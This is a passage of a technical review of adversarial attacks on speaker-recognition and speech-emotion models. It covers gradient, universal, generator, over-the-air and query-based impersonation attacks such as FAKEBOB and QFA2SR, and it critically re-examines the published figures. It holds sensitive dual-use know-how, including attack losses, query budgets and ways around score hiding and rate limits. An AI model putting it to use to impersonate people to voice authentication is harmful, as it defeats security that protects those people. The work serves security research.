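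Speaker recognition systems without neural networks are also vulnerable. Li and colleagues attacked i-vector systems, which were the standard before neural embeddings. An i-vector system compares the statistics of a recording's sounds with those of an average speaker and condenses the differences into a few hundred numbers. A single gradient step with ε = 1, measured on the features, raised false acceptances from 7.2% to 96.9%, but a step with ε = 5 raised them only to 18.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that such a large perturbation acts as ordinary noise, which doesn't help an impostor. One would also expect a single step that long to work less well, because the gradient holds only near the starting point.

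X-vectors replaced i-vectors. An x-vector network processes the recording frame by frame, then computes the embedding from the mean and standard deviation of the results over time. In *x-Vectors Meet Adversarial Attacks*, Villalba, Zhang and Dehak (2020) altered the waveform itself and found three leading x-vector networks highly vulnerable, even at signal-to-noise ratios of 30 to 60 dB.

The most complete early comparison of methods is *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*. Its model identified 251 speakers with 94% accuracy. With ε = 0.002, the one-step attack cut accuracy to 25%, a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same kind of limit to 2%, and 100 steps of projected gradient descent to 0%. The one-step and 100-step perturbations were about 30 dB below the speech. As with the i-vectors, a larger ε made the one-step attack weaker.

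The L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack also reached 0%, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 75 dB, where the perturbation has less than a five-thousandth of the speech's amplitude. For speech at an ordinary level, that is on average less than one step of a 16-bit file, so saving the altered clip in that format could round much of the perturbation away. All the attacks in this comparison had the easiest possible goal, because they were untargeted and the system could not output "none of them".

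### Current embedding models

Verifiers have become far more accurate since then, but not noticeably harder to attack. Wang and colleagues paired recordings of 5,669 speakers with recordings of other people and tried to make verifiers accept each pair as the same speaker. They attacked four models with equal error rates between 1.0% and 2.1% on a standard test: ECAPA-TDNN, an x-vector network, a ResNet (a deep convolutional network) and RawNet3, which takes raw audio samples. When they knew the model, the attack had a 100% success rate on all four.

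In 2026, Bai and colleagues tested attacks on four models with equal error rates of 0.20% to 1.25% on clean speech. The attacks changed each audio sample by at most 30 steps on the 16-bit scale. On ECAPA-TDNN, the momentum attack raised the equal error rate from 1.25% to 27% after 10 iterations, 69% after 50 and 81% after 200. After 200 iterations, most combinations of attack and model were at around 80%, including those with the model that had started at 0.20%. The average signal-to-noise ratio was still above 30 dB.

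An equal error rate of 80% means that, at the threshold where the two error rates match, the system accepts 80% of impostors and rejects 80% of genuine speakers. Reversing every decision would reduce both rates to 20%, whereas moving the threshold lowers one only by raising the other.

For evasion alone, the natural limit of the equal error rate is closer to 50%, where altered recordings of a speaker score no better than recordings of strangers. In *An Effective Energy Mask-Based Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (Park and Kim, 2026), six attacks raised the equal error rates of three models from 0.01–6.4% to 40–44%. Two of these attacks confine the perturbation to the louder parts of the speech.

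Researchers disagree about how much these attacks help an impersonator. The impersonation loss includes the victim's enrolled embedding, which researchers usually compute from the victim's enrolment recording. Sankala, Parvathala and colleagues (2025) call this self-defeating in *Adversarial Attacks on Text-dependent Speaker Verification System*, because an attacker who has that recording could simply play it to the system. The objection is strong when the verifier accepts any words and doesn't check for replays, but weaker when it does check. It doesn't apply to evasion, where the enrolled voice is the attacker's own.

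Sankala and colleagues therefore studied systems that require a spoken password. Their attacker has recordings of the victim, but none with the password. The attack raises the similarity to all of these recordings at once, in the hope that the result will also match the one that is missing:

L = Σᵢ max(θ − s(E(x + δ), E(wᵢ)), −κ)

The wᵢ are recordings of the victim saying other things, θ is the threshold, and κ sets how far above it each score should go. The test used 62 speakers, ten passwords and a verifier built on WavLM, a large network pretrained on unlabelled speech. When the attacker started from the victim saying the wrong words, the verifier accepted 64% of comparisons with the real password recordings. The figure was 61% for an impostor saying the right password and 42% for an impostor saying the wrong words. The perturbations were 30 to 35 dB below the speech.

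Success also varied by password. "Okay Google" was the hardest to attack, while a long sentence about birthday parties was highly vulnerable. The test was still easier for the attacker than real life, because the "other things" were the nine remaining passwords from the same collection, not ordinary conversation.

### One perturbation for many recordings

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every recording, which takes time and requires the recording in advance. A universal perturbation is a single signal that works on many recordings, including ones that the attacker has never heard. To find one, the attacker minimises the average loss over a collection of training recordings:

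minimise over δ the average of J(x + δ, t) over many x, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where t is the target speaker. The perturbation can't rely on the details of any one clip, so it needs a pattern that pushes most voices towards the same target. It usually has to be louder as a result.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, built such perturbations for an x-vector system that identified 109 English speakers with 92.8% accuracy. Each perturbation lasted one second and repeated to fill the length of the recording. They made one for each of the 109 speakers and added it to test recordings of the other 108:

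| ε | Peak of perturbation relative to peak of speech | Average success | Range across targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −18.8 dB | 99.95% | 98.5–100% |
| 0.03 | −23.3 dB | 98.4% | 95.3–99.9% |
| 0.01 | −34.0 dB | 83.8% | 53.3–95.5% |

At the smallest ε, some speakers were much easier to imitate than others. Adding a finished perturbation took about 0.015 seconds, while computing a new one took at least 15 seconds, a thousandfold difference that the paper reports as a hundredfold. A 2021 follow-up by Xie, Li and colleagues, *Real-time, Robust and Adaptive Universal Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, adjusted the perturbation's volume to each utterance and reported about 90% success on two kinds of speaker-recognition system.

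The decibel figures in the table compare peak levels, which makes the perturbation seem quieter than it is. Speech reaches its peak only occasionally, while a perturbation held at its limit stays at that level throughout. When *DUAP* re-tested the method, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio was 11.9 dB, and an automatic quality model rated the result 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. Xie and colleagues had described their noise levels as almost imperceptible.

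The re-test also showed that a universal perturbation can depend closely on its model. On a task with 81 enrolled speakers, the method succeeded 73% of the time on ECAPA-TDNN but less than 4% of the time on four other neural networks. *DUAP*'s own perturbation, trained on three networks at once, succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on all six systems tested. But its signal-to-noise ratio was −7 dB, so the perturbation had about five times the power of the speech. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about attacks that people wouldn't notice.

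### Networks that write the perturbation

The attacker can also train a generator network G so that, for a recording x, x + G(x) fools the speaker model. This is a compromise between adding one fixed signal to every recording and running a new optimisation for each. Training is slow and needs the speaker model's gradients, but afterwards each new recording takes a single pass through G.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Fool the Speaker Recognition*, used a small generator with five convolutional blocks to attack SincNet, a network that takes raw audio samples, on 462 speakers. Their loss had three parts. One reduced the correct speaker's lead in score over the runner-up, another penalised large perturbations, and the third was meant to keep the words clear by penalising changes in the output of a separate network that recognises speech sounds.

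The generator caused SincNet to misidentify the speaker in 99.2% of sentences. When the attack aimed for a specific speaker, it succeeded 72.1% of the time on average across five targets, ranging from 57.6% to 91.4%. It took about 0.04 seconds per second of speech on an ordinary processor. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 57.2 dB comes from a formula that squares the ratio of powers. The usual definition gives 28.6 dB.

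The generator of Bhattacharya and colleagues alters a compressed version of the recording instead of the waveform itself. A neural audio codec uses one network to compress the recording into a much shorter series of vectors and another to turn the vectors back into sound. Between these two steps, the generator changes the vectors according to the target speaker's embedding. Against ECAPA-TDNN, 99.8% of targeted attempts succeeded, and each attempt took 3.5 milliseconds on a graphics card.

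That success rate is higher than any of the slower methods achieved in the same comparison, but the methods weren't equally constrained. The others limited the change to each sample or penalised changes to the waveform, while this generator limited only the change to the codec's vectors, where a small change can alter the sound considerably. Bhattacharya and colleagues report no signal-to-noise ratio, quality score or listening test, so it is unclear whether the clips still sound like the original speaker. If they don't, the method is closer to voice conversion than to an adversarial attack.

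### Through the air

So far the attacker has handed the model a file. A smart speaker or a door lock has only a microphone, so the altered recording has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and the microphone before the model gets it. Small loudspeakers reproduce some frequencies weakly and distort at high volume. Walls and furniture add echoes. The microphone has its own uneven response, and it also picks up background noise. Apart from the distortion, one can describe all of this as

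y = r ∗ (x + δ) + n

where n is noise and r is the room impulse response, the sound that would arrive if the loudspeaker produced a single sharp click. The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of the signal. With x′ for x + δ, sample i of the received sound is

yᵢ = r₀x′ᵢ + r₁x′ᵢ₋₁ + r₂x′ᵢ₋₂ + … + nᵢ

An attack on a file depends on every sample of δ having the right sign. Playback mixes each sample with earlier ones, so the signs no longer match those of the gradient. For example, if an equally strong echo arrives one sample later, two neighbouring changes of +0.01 and −0.01 cancel out. The voice remains recognisable because its identifying features are strong and spread over many samples.

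The attacker's remedy is to include playback in the training. Instead of the loss for a clean file, the attacker minimises the average over many rooms:

minimise over δ the average of J(r ∗ (x + δ), t) over many x and r

To score well on this average, a perturbation has to shift the model's output in the intended direction under most patterns of echoes, not just one exact pattern.

Xie and colleagues simulated a room measuring 5 × 5 × 3 metres and placed the loudspeaker and microphone in 120 random arrangements. They used 100 arrangements for training, choosing one at random for each update, and kept 20 for testing. Without this training, success at the loudest setting fell from 99.95% when the audio was supplied as a file to 1.33% in the simulated room, close to the rate for guessing among 109 speakers. With it, success in the simulated room was 90.19% at the loudest setting and 78.25% at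 the quietest.

These results show that the training works for new positions in the same room. They are weaker evidence for new rooms or real equipment, because the simulation left out the distortions of the loudspeaker and microphone. It also sent the voice and the perturbation along the same path. In the attack Xie and colleagues had in mind, the two sounds would come from different places, because the attacker would hide a loudspeaker near a person who was talking.

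Wang and colleagues played altered recordings through three loudspeakers costing about $50 to $300 and recorded them on three phones 0.3 metres away in a soundproof studio. For RawNet3, they also trained a network to predict how a recording would sound after playback. The attack started from the predicted sound and continued until the altered recording also succeeded after simulated playback. Kamel and colleagues report another attack on a known model that worked half the time when played aloud.

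| Attack | Speaker model | Success as a file | Success played aloud | Playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, universal | x-vector | 99.95% | 1.33% | simulated room |
| The same, trained over rooms | x-vector | not reported | 90.19% | simulated room |
| Wang and colleagues, one perturbation per recording | ECAPA-TDNN, ResNet, x-vector | 100% | 100% | studio, 0.3 m |
| The same | RawNet3 | 100% | 33.5% | studio, 0.3 m |
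| The same, with simulated playback | RawNet3 | not reported | 66.9% | studio, 0.3 m |
| Attack described by Kamel and colleagues | not named | 98% | 50% | physical playback |

The three models that showed no loss in the studio use mel-based features, while RawNet3 learns its features from the raw samples. Wang and colleagues think this explains the difference, because mel-based features approximate human hearing and change less under playback. For instance, a slight delay shifts every sample but hardly affects the energy in a 25-millisecond frame.

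This can't be the whole explanation, because the x-vector system that withstood untrained perturbations in the simulated room also used mel-based features. The distance probably matters too. At 0.3 metres in a soundproof studio, the microphone picks up almost only the direct sound, whereas elsewhere in a room the echoes can be as strong as the voice. The 100% figures are therefore close to a best case for the attacker. Success also varied with the equipment. Without the simulated playback, it ranged from 22% to 48% against RawNet3, depending on the loudspeaker and phone.

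A telephone call adds further obstacles. A line with 8,000 samples a second carries nothing above 4,000 Hz, so it would remove the strongest part of the perturbations that Li and colleagues generated against SincNet, which lay between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz. An attacker who knows about the line can restrict the perturbation to lower frequencies. The codec is harder to plan for because it compresses speech by rounding values to a limited set. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs an approximation to optimise the perturbation through the codec.

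None of these experiments sent an altered recording through a telephone codec. Kreuk and colleagues came closest by using NTIMIT, which consists of speech that had passed through telephone lines, but they added their perturbation after that transmission.

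## Changing the recognised speaker without access to the model

Operators rarely expose a model's parameters, so Kamel and colleagues treat results on known models as an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve. If the system returns a similarity score for each recording, an attacker without access to the model can see whether a change helped even while the system still rejects the recording. If it returns only its decision, almost all small changes leave the output the same, so the attacker can't tell which ones helped. An attacker who gets no output before the real attempt has to rely on transfer from another model.

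### Following the score

*Who is Real Bob?*, by Chen and colleagues, presents FAKEBOB, an attack that uses the scores the recognition system returns. They describe it as the first targeted black-box attack on speaker recognition.

Suppose the attacker wants an open-set system to report person t. One loss covers both conditions for this, the highest score and a score of at least θ:

f(x) = max(max(θ, max over i ≠ t of Sᵢ(x)) − Sₜ(x), −κ)

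This is the Carlini–Wagner loss, except that the target speaker's score must also exceed the threshold θ, and κ again sets the margin. A verifier scores only one speaker, so the inner part is just θ − S(x). FAKEBOB minimises the loss while keeping every sample within ε of the original.

The attacker doesn't know the threshold θ, so FAKEBOB estimates it. It starts with a recording that the system rejects, whose best score must be below θ, and sets a goal about a tenth higher than that score. It then alters the recording until the score reaches the goal. If the system still rejects the recording, FAKEBOB raises the goal by the same amount and tries again, until the system accepts. The score at acceptance is the estimate, so it can't be below θ. In tests on an i-vector system with five thresholds between 1.45 and 1.84, the estimates were 0.02 or 0.03 too high and took 10 to 13 minutes each.

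For a verifier, θ does not affect the direction of the search, because a constant has no gradient. It only determines when the attacker stops. In an open-set system, it also determines whether the attacker tries to lower a competitor's score.

That leaves the gradient. FAKEBOB makes 50 copies of the current recording, adds a little random noise to each, and has the system score them all. If uⱼ is the noise in copy j and σ its strength, the estimate is

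g ≈ (1 / 50σ) · Σⱼ f(x + σuⱼ) uⱼ

The noises come in opposite pairs, u and −u. Each pair contributes u to the gradient estimate, multiplied by the loss with u added minus the loss with u subtracted. The attack then moves each audio sample a small step against the sign of the estimate, as in the basic iterative method, and starts again with 50 new noisy copies.

The gradient estimate is very rough because it is based on 25 independent directions, while a four-second clip has 64,000 samples. Its cosine with the true gradient is typically only about √(25/64,000), or 0.02. The attack needs thousands of queries because the small component along the true gradient has to add up over many steps, while the noise largely cancels.

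With ε = 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, 99% of FAKEBOB's recordings were recognised as the chosen speaker. This held for verification and both kinds of identification, on an i-vector system and on a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical method. The perturbations were about 30 dB below the speech. In open-set identification, the attack averaged 86 rounds of 50 queries on the i-vector system (4,300 queries) and 38 rounds on the GMM (1,900 queries). All 100 attempts on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, succeeded, using about 2,500 queries on average.

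The Talentedsoft result is more convincing because, without any attack, Talentedsoft accepted only 0.15% of impostors. Chen and colleagues had set the thresholds of their own systems so low that the systems accepted about 10% of impostors, even without an attack. Each test had only five enrolled speakers.

Attacks took more queries when the attacker and victim had different genders. On the i-vector system, a same-gender attack took 32 rounds (1,600 queries) and a cross-gender attack took 140 (7,000 queries). The difference was smaller on the GMM, with 31 rounds for same-gender attacks and 45 for cross-gender ones. The open-set success rates were mixed. Cross-gender attacks succeeded 100% of the time on the i-vector system, compared with 98% for same-gender attacks, and these figures were reversed on the GMM. Each difference amounts to one recording in 50, although Chen and colleagues write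 that success was lower across genders.

### When the answer is only yes or no

For a system that reveals only its decision, Duan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples*, give the attacker's loss as

L(x + δ) = D(x, x + δ) if the system reports the target, and +∞ otherwise

where D measures how far the altered recording is from the original. The infinity causes the trouble. A rejection doesn't reveal whether the recording was nearly good enough, so the attacker can't start from an ordinary recording and improve it bit by bit. The usual way round this is to start from a recording that the system already accepts as the target. The attacker then moves it towards the source recording in small steps, checking each time that the system still accepts it.

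According to *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the decision-based attack Occam achieves 100% success on commercial services after about 10,000 queries. Duan and colleagues say it also needs a sentence of the victim's speech.

A high success rate means little for such an attack, because the starting point can already have the desired label. *MixedTruth* (2026) tested a synthetic-speech detector against an attack with access only to the detector's labels. Within 100 queries, the attack reached the wrong label for nearly every clip, but only 0.13% of the clips met all the conditions for a valid attack, which included preserving the words and the speaker's identity. After 5,000 queries, the share was 9.75%. A speaker recogniser may behave differently, but an attacker would still have to use most of the queries to make the recording resemble its source again.

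### Borrowing another model

Chen and colleagues also tested how well FAKEBOB's recordings transfer to systems that the attack never queried. They raised ε from 0.002 to 0.05 and required a larger margin κ. Nine other systems then identified recordings made on the GMM as the chosen speaker 34% to 68% of the time. Recordings made on the i-vector system succeeded every time on five systems that differed from it in one setting, but only 5% of the time on the GMM.

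The same method worked 26% of the time on open-set identification by Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Doubling ε to 0.1 raised this to 34%, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.2 dB, meaning the perturbation had 60% of the speech's power. Azure's verification service refused 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report this as a 10% success rate, but it is 0.5% of all 200 recordings.

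Quieter perturbations transferred much worse. In the 2023 tests for *QFA2SR*, FAKEBOB's recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 12 dB, and three commercial services recognised only 0% to 5% of them as the chosen speaker in open-set identification.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting to the substitute. One second of audio has 16,000 values to adjust, compared with 3,072 for a small colour picture, so an attack can easily exploit quirks that only one model has. The real system may have been trained on other voices, use other acoustic features, or turn embeddings into scores differently, and any of these differences can make the attack fail. Even when a substitute had the same design, training data, features and scoring method as the target, fewer than 6% of recordings transferred to most targets. FAKEBOB's perfect transfer between closely related systems suggests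 that a loud perturbation with a large margin can transfer better.

QFA2SR makes overfitting harder, much as training over many simulated rooms makes a perturbation survive playback. It builds the perturbation on four substitute systems at once. At every step it also applies random changes, such as echoes, noise, a different speed, and missing moments or frequencies. A trick that works on only one model, or only at one speed, then gains little. The four losses need rescaling first, because some systems give scores between −1 and 1 while others have no limits, and the largest numbers would dominate:

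fₖ′ = (fₖ − μₖ) / sₖ

Here μₖ and sₖ are the running mean and standard deviation of the loss on system k.

On Azure, the ordinary basic iterative method transferred 18.9% of the time. Using a loss that simply raises the target's score increased this to 27.2%, adding the four substitutes to 42.8%, and adding the random changes to 89.6%. The random changes help only when the attacker can compute exact gradients on the substitutes. With FAKEBOB's estimated gradients, they cut success from 17.5% to 3.8%.

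The 89.6% success rate applies when the attacker has the same recordings the victim enrolled with. More realistically, the attacker would have other recordings of the victim, and success was then 82.8% on Azure, 39.5% on iFlytek and 27.4% on Talentedsoft. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 11 dB, so the added noise was far from faint. The attacker also needs a large collection of speech to train the substitute models, but such collections are public. Chen and colleagues at first assumed that the attacker had recordings of everyone else enrolled, but leaving these out made almost no difference to targeted attacks. When the attack audio was played aloud, it got past three voice assistants 46% to 70% of the time.

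Duan and colleagues reduced the speech required from the victim to a single eight-second sample. A voice-conversion program uses this sample to turn other people's speech into the victim's voice, starting from a speaker with a similar pitch and repeating the conversion five times. They then train six substitute models on this synthetic "parrot speech". The perturbation consists of everyday sounds instead of noise.

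| Attack, without queries | Same gender | Different gender |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot training | 60.2% | 54.6% |
| QFA2SR | 40.0% | 29.7% |
| FAKEBOB | 11.3% | 6.9% |

These figures are Duan and colleagues' averages over four open-source systems, each used for verification and both kinds of identification, so they do not show the effect of the threshold. Within one gender, parrot training succeeded 75% to 81% of the time in closed-set identification, but only 51% to 58% of the time where the score also had to reach θ. Success in open-set identification fell from 55.2% to 21.3% with two seconds of the victim's speech instead of eight.

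On smart speakers from Amazon, Google and Apple, 28 of 48 attempts succeeded when the speaker and the victim were the same gender, and 23 of 48 when they were different genders. The enrolled victims were synthetic voices from Google's text-to-speech service, so the results are weaker evidence about real people.

An attacker who can synthesise the victim's voice may not need a perturbation. In Duan and colleagues' tests, a closed-set classifier took 92% of the best program's converted speech for the victim. In the FAKEBOB paper, Chen and colleagues had given one reason to use a perturbation anyway, which is that somebody who knows the victim may be within earshot and would notice an imitation. That reason doesn't apply when no person hears the audio. Perturbation was also more successful than cloning in the QFA2SR tests. Cloned voices got past Azure's verification 10% of the time and past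 that of the Chinese company Jingdong 40% of the time, compared with 62% and 66% for QFA2SR. But the cloning method dated from 2018, so the comparison is probably out of date.

### Searching among voices

In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to using scores and argued that FAKEBOB searches the wrong space. A three-second recording has 48,000 samples, and very few of the possible changes to them have much to do with whose voice it is. A speech generator offers a smaller space to search because it produces speech from a short list of numbers that describes the voice. The set of all such lists is its latent space.

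A smaller space isn't enough by itself. In an ordinary generator, two similar lists can produce voices that a speaker model places far apart, so a score says little about where to look next. Hwang and colleagues therefore retrained a text-to-speech model, YourTTS, to reverse a speaker model F that the attacker owns. Given an embedding, the generator should produce speech that F maps back to the same embedding. If aᵢ is a training recording and bᵢ the speech generated from its embedding, the training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

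L₁ = average over i of 1 − s(F(aᵢ), F(bᵢ))

L₂ = average over i and j of |s(F(aᵢ), F(aⱼ)) − s(F(bᵢ), F(bⱼ))|

The first keeps each voice in its place, and the second preserves the similarities between voices. The second matters because the attack targets a system other than F, and the method relies on different models arranging voices in roughly the same way. On one of the five target models, the search at a strict threshold succeeded 6% of the time with L₁ alone and every time with both.

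Hwang and colleagues then ran a noisy-copy search like FAKEBOB's in this aligned space. It always succeeded and took about 300 queries on average, compared with 6,300 for a search on the raw audio and 4,400 for one using the original YourTTS.

A second version needs only 50 queries and no search. The attacker submits 50 prepared recordings x₁ to x₅₀ and notes the scores. If the target system arranges voices much as F does, each score is roughly

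sᵢ ≈ F(xᵢ) · v

where v is the victim's unknown embedding as F would compute it. The attacker knows every F(xᵢ), so these are 50 linear equations for v. They can't fully determine an embedding of several hundred numbers, but they give an estimate, which the generator turns into speech.

At the equal-error-rate threshold, this speech passed as the victim 91.65% of the time on the most vulnerable of the five models and 62.23% of the time on the least vulnerable. At a stricter threshold, it passed 17% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. For the most vulnerable model, the stricter threshold raised the required cosine similarity from about 0.34 to 0.45.

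This is a serious result for voice authentication because the attacker needs no recording of the victim. It demonstrates impersonation, but it doesn't show that a recording can sound unchanged to people while a model identifies it as someone else. The attack generates new synthetic speech, so it has no source recording to stay close to and no ε, and the success rate counts only whether the target model accepts the speech. Comparing its 300 queries with FAKEBOB's 4,300 would be misleading, because FAKEBOB also had to preserve the original recording. The comparison with 6,300 is fair, because Hwang and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation there as well.

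All of these models were openly available. Hwang and colleagues report that by early 2025 the major commercial providers restricted or prohibited such tests, and that their own request for permission failed.

### Hidden scores and limited attempts

Chen and colleagues report that in 2023 Jingdong's speaker-recognition service allowed two queries a second and 500 a day, and charged 500 yuan per 1,000 queries. The last column below applies these query limits to each attack's query count.

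| Attack | What the system must reveal | Speech of the victim | Queries in preparation | Time at Jingdong's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAKEBOB, open-set | scores | none | 1,900–4,300 | 4–9 days |
| Occam | decisions | one sentence | about 10,000 | 20 days |
| Hwang and colleagues, search | scores | none | about 300 | 2.5 minutes |
| Hwang and colleagues, fixed recordings | scores | none | 50 | 25 seconds |
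| QFA2SR | nothing | several recordings | 0 | none |
| Parrot training | nothing | 8 seconds | 0 | none |

Hiding the scores blocks FAKEBOB and both of Hwang and colleagues' attacks as published. Azure gave only its decision and one of three confidence levels, so the FAKEBOB team had to rely on transfer there. But an attacker may still be able to get a score that the customer never sees. Hwang and colleagues note that services often send the score to the app even when the app displays only yes or no, and that a phone which makes the comparison itself is under its owner's control.

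A daily query limit hindered the older query attacks, but it hardly affects one that needs 50 queries. Locking an account after a few failed attempts would still stop it. Operators can also watch for suspicious patterns, since decision-based attacks often send up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026). But the 50 recordings in Hwang and colleagues' attack are deliberately unlike one another in F's embedding space, so a check for near-copies might well miss them.

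Hiding scores and limiting daily queries do little against transfer attacks, because the attacker doesn't query the system until the real attempt. A single attempt may fail, but the chance of success rises quickly with repeated attempts. QFA2SR got past Jingdong's verification 66% of the time with a single recording and 96% of the time within four queries, so locking an account after five failures would have come too late in nearly every case.

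## Changing the recognised emotion

Attacks on emotion classifiers use the same methods to find perturbations as attacks on speaker recognition. The success of an emotion attack is harder to judge, because listeners often disagree about the emotion in a clip.

### Cues for people and cues for models

Speech carries emotion through pitch, tempo, intensity and spectrum, according to Facchinetti and colleagues. Angry speech tends to be louder and faster than sad speech, with a higher pitch and more energy at high frequencies. Some models use direct measurements of these cues. *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Rana and Qadir, 2018) used eGeMAPS, a standard set of 88 measurements of pitch, loudness, timing and spectrum. Other models learn their own cues from a spectrogram or the raw samples.

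Many recent models start from a pretrained network such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM, which has learned general patterns from a large amount of speech without emotion labels. As Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *STAA-Net*, these networks capture linguistic as well as acoustic properties. A classifier built on one can therefore also use the words. The words don't help on EmoDB or EMOVO, where the actors speak the same sentences in every emotion, but in IEMOCAP's acted scenes an apology or an insult is a clue to the emotion.

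A quiet perturbation barely changes the cues people use to recognise emotion. A perturbation 30 dB below the speech has a thousandth of its power. If it is unrelated to the speech, it raises the overall level by about 0.004 dB, but listeners need about 1 dB to notice a difference. It doesn't change the timing of the words, and the vibration of the vocal folds remains by far the strongest repeating pattern in the sound.

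The model's input can still change a great deal, because a log-mel spectrogram records the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. If a band holds only a ten-thousandth of the speech's power and the attacker puts the whole perturbation there, the energy in that band rises elevenfold, or by 10.4 dB. This changes the spectrogram as much as an elevenfold rise in the loudest band would, but a listener may miss it because louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask it.

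Whether the label changes depends on how far the perturbation moves the model's internal representation. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, give a simple condition for this. Let z(x) be the list of numbers that a pretrained network passes to the emotion classifier, and let the classifier score each emotion j as wⱼ · z + bⱼ. If the model currently recognises emotion y, the distance from z(x) to the boundary with a rival emotion j is

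mⱼ = ((w_y − wⱼ) · z(x) + b_y − bⱼ) / ‖w_y − wⱼ‖₂

The label cannot change as long as

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ < m

where m is the distance to the nearest boundary. Neither side has a term for pitch, loudness or anything else that a listener would recognise. An attacker only has to carry z across the nearest boundary, through whatever small changes the network responds to. A movement longer than m may still fail, because it can run alongside the boundary instead of across it.

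### Noise and distortion that ignore the model

After Gong and Poellabauer's gradient attack of 2017, Latif and colleagues tried a method that needs no gradient. They considered gradient attacks impractical against systems that first compute features like eGeMAPS. They took recordings of a café, a meeting and a station, matched their level to the background noise already in each clip, and then multiplied the added noise by a factor between 0.1 and 2.

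Their model sorted speech into only two classes, positive and negative. At the highest factor, its error rate rose from 44% to 67% on IEMOCAP and from 32% to 57% on FAU-AIBO, which contains recordings of German children playing with a robot dog. Five listeners compared altered clips with the originals and could not tell them apart in 96% of cases for IEMOCAP and 91% for FAU-AIBO.

Latif and colleagues called this the first black-box attack on speech emotion recognition. But they didn't fit the noise to the model, so the experiment is closer to a test of the model's robustness to background noise. Error rates of 57% and 67% are surprising for such noise, because they are worse than guessing between two labels. The paper also gives two different maximum error rates for café noise on FAU-AIBO, 57% and 69%.

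Gao, Yan and Dong (2022), in *Black-box adversarial attacks through speech distortion for speech emotion recognition*, changed the voice itself, with three methods borrowed from voice privacy. One warps the frequency axis, much as a longer or shorter vocal tract would. Another, the McAdams transformation, shifts the resonances that give vowels their character. If a resonance sits at angle θ on a scale from 0 to π, its new position is

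θ′ = θ^α

and α = 1 leaves the voice as it was. The remaining method smooths out rapid changes in the strength of each frequency.

At α = 0.8, the McAdams transformation cut three models' accuracy on four IEMOCAP emotions from 64–78% to about 9–10%. The word error rate of a transcription system, which Gao and colleagues used to measure speech quality, rose from 11% to 17%. The system could still recognise most of the words, but that is little evidence that the emotion was preserved. Shifting a voice's resonances also changes how it sounds, so these clips are adversarial examples only in a loose sense.

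Here too, the accuracy under attack is lower than it should be. Random guessing among four emotions would be right 25% of the time, and a general distortion has no obvious way of making a model do much worse. Even a slight warp of the frequency axis cut one model's accuracy from 75% to 20%, although its design's developers had trained it on speech with varied vocal-tract lengths to make it more tolerant. Somebody should repeat the experiment before others rely on its figures.

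Audible changes can also remove the emotion for human listeners. *Emotionless* (2019) describes a system that converts emotional speech to a neutral style before sending it to a voice assistant. It reduced emotion recognition accuracy by 96%, but 35% of the words were then transcribed incorrectly. If the conversion works as intended, a listener would also hear a neutral speaker, so a model that labels the speech neutral would be correct.

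### Gradient attacks on spectrograms

In *Generating and Protecting Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Speech-Based Emotion Recognition Models*, Ren, Baird and colleagues (2020) used the fast gradient sign method to attack three convolutional networks, applying it to log-mel spectrograms from DEMoS, a collection of Italian speech. Facchinetti and colleagues report that average recall fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as ε increased. Average recall is the share of correct answers for each emotion, averaged over the emotions so that rare ones count equally. Studies of DEMoS usually distinguish seven emotions, so the strongest one-step attack left the models only a little above the 0.14 expected from guessing.

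In 2024, Facchinetti and colleagues compared seven attacks on three collections of acted speech: EmoDB in German, EMOVO in Italian, and RAVDESS, in which 24 professional actors speak English. The models classified spectrograms of three-second clips into five emotions. Before the attacks, accuracy was 91% on EmoDB and RAVDESS and 87% on EMOVO.

Those figures probably overstate the model's performance. The researchers made eight extra versions of each clip by changing its pitch or speed, then split the data at random. The test set therefore contained actors whose voices the model had been trained on, and possibly altered versions of the training clips.

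All seven attacks reduced accuracy, though one that changed only a handful of spectrogram values had much less effect. The fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to about 10% on EmoDB. Three iterative methods, including the Carlini–Wagner attack, reduced it to between 5% and 9% on each collection. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack produced the lowest accuracy, 1% to 2% on all three. It calculates how each value in the spectrogram affects the score of each label. It then selects the values that do most to raise a wrong label's score and lower the correct label's, changes them by a fixed amount, and repeats until the model's label switches. All these results except the weakest attack's are well below the 20% expected from guessing, which shows that the attacks pushed the models towards wrong labels rather than just hiding the emotion.

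On EmoDB, an attack with access only to the model's decisions reduced accuracy further than any gradient method except the saliency attack. As with the decision-based attacks on speaker recognition, the low accuracy is hard to interpret without a measure of how close the altered inputs were to the originals.

Facchinetti and colleagues concluded that English was somewhat more vulnerable and Italian somewhat more resistant, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy under the five gradient attacks averaged 6.3% for German, 6.7% for English and 6.8% for Italian. The study also used only one collection per language, each with its own actors, sentences and choice of emotions. The attacks worked better on male voices in 9 of 15 comparisons, a split that could easily arise by chance.

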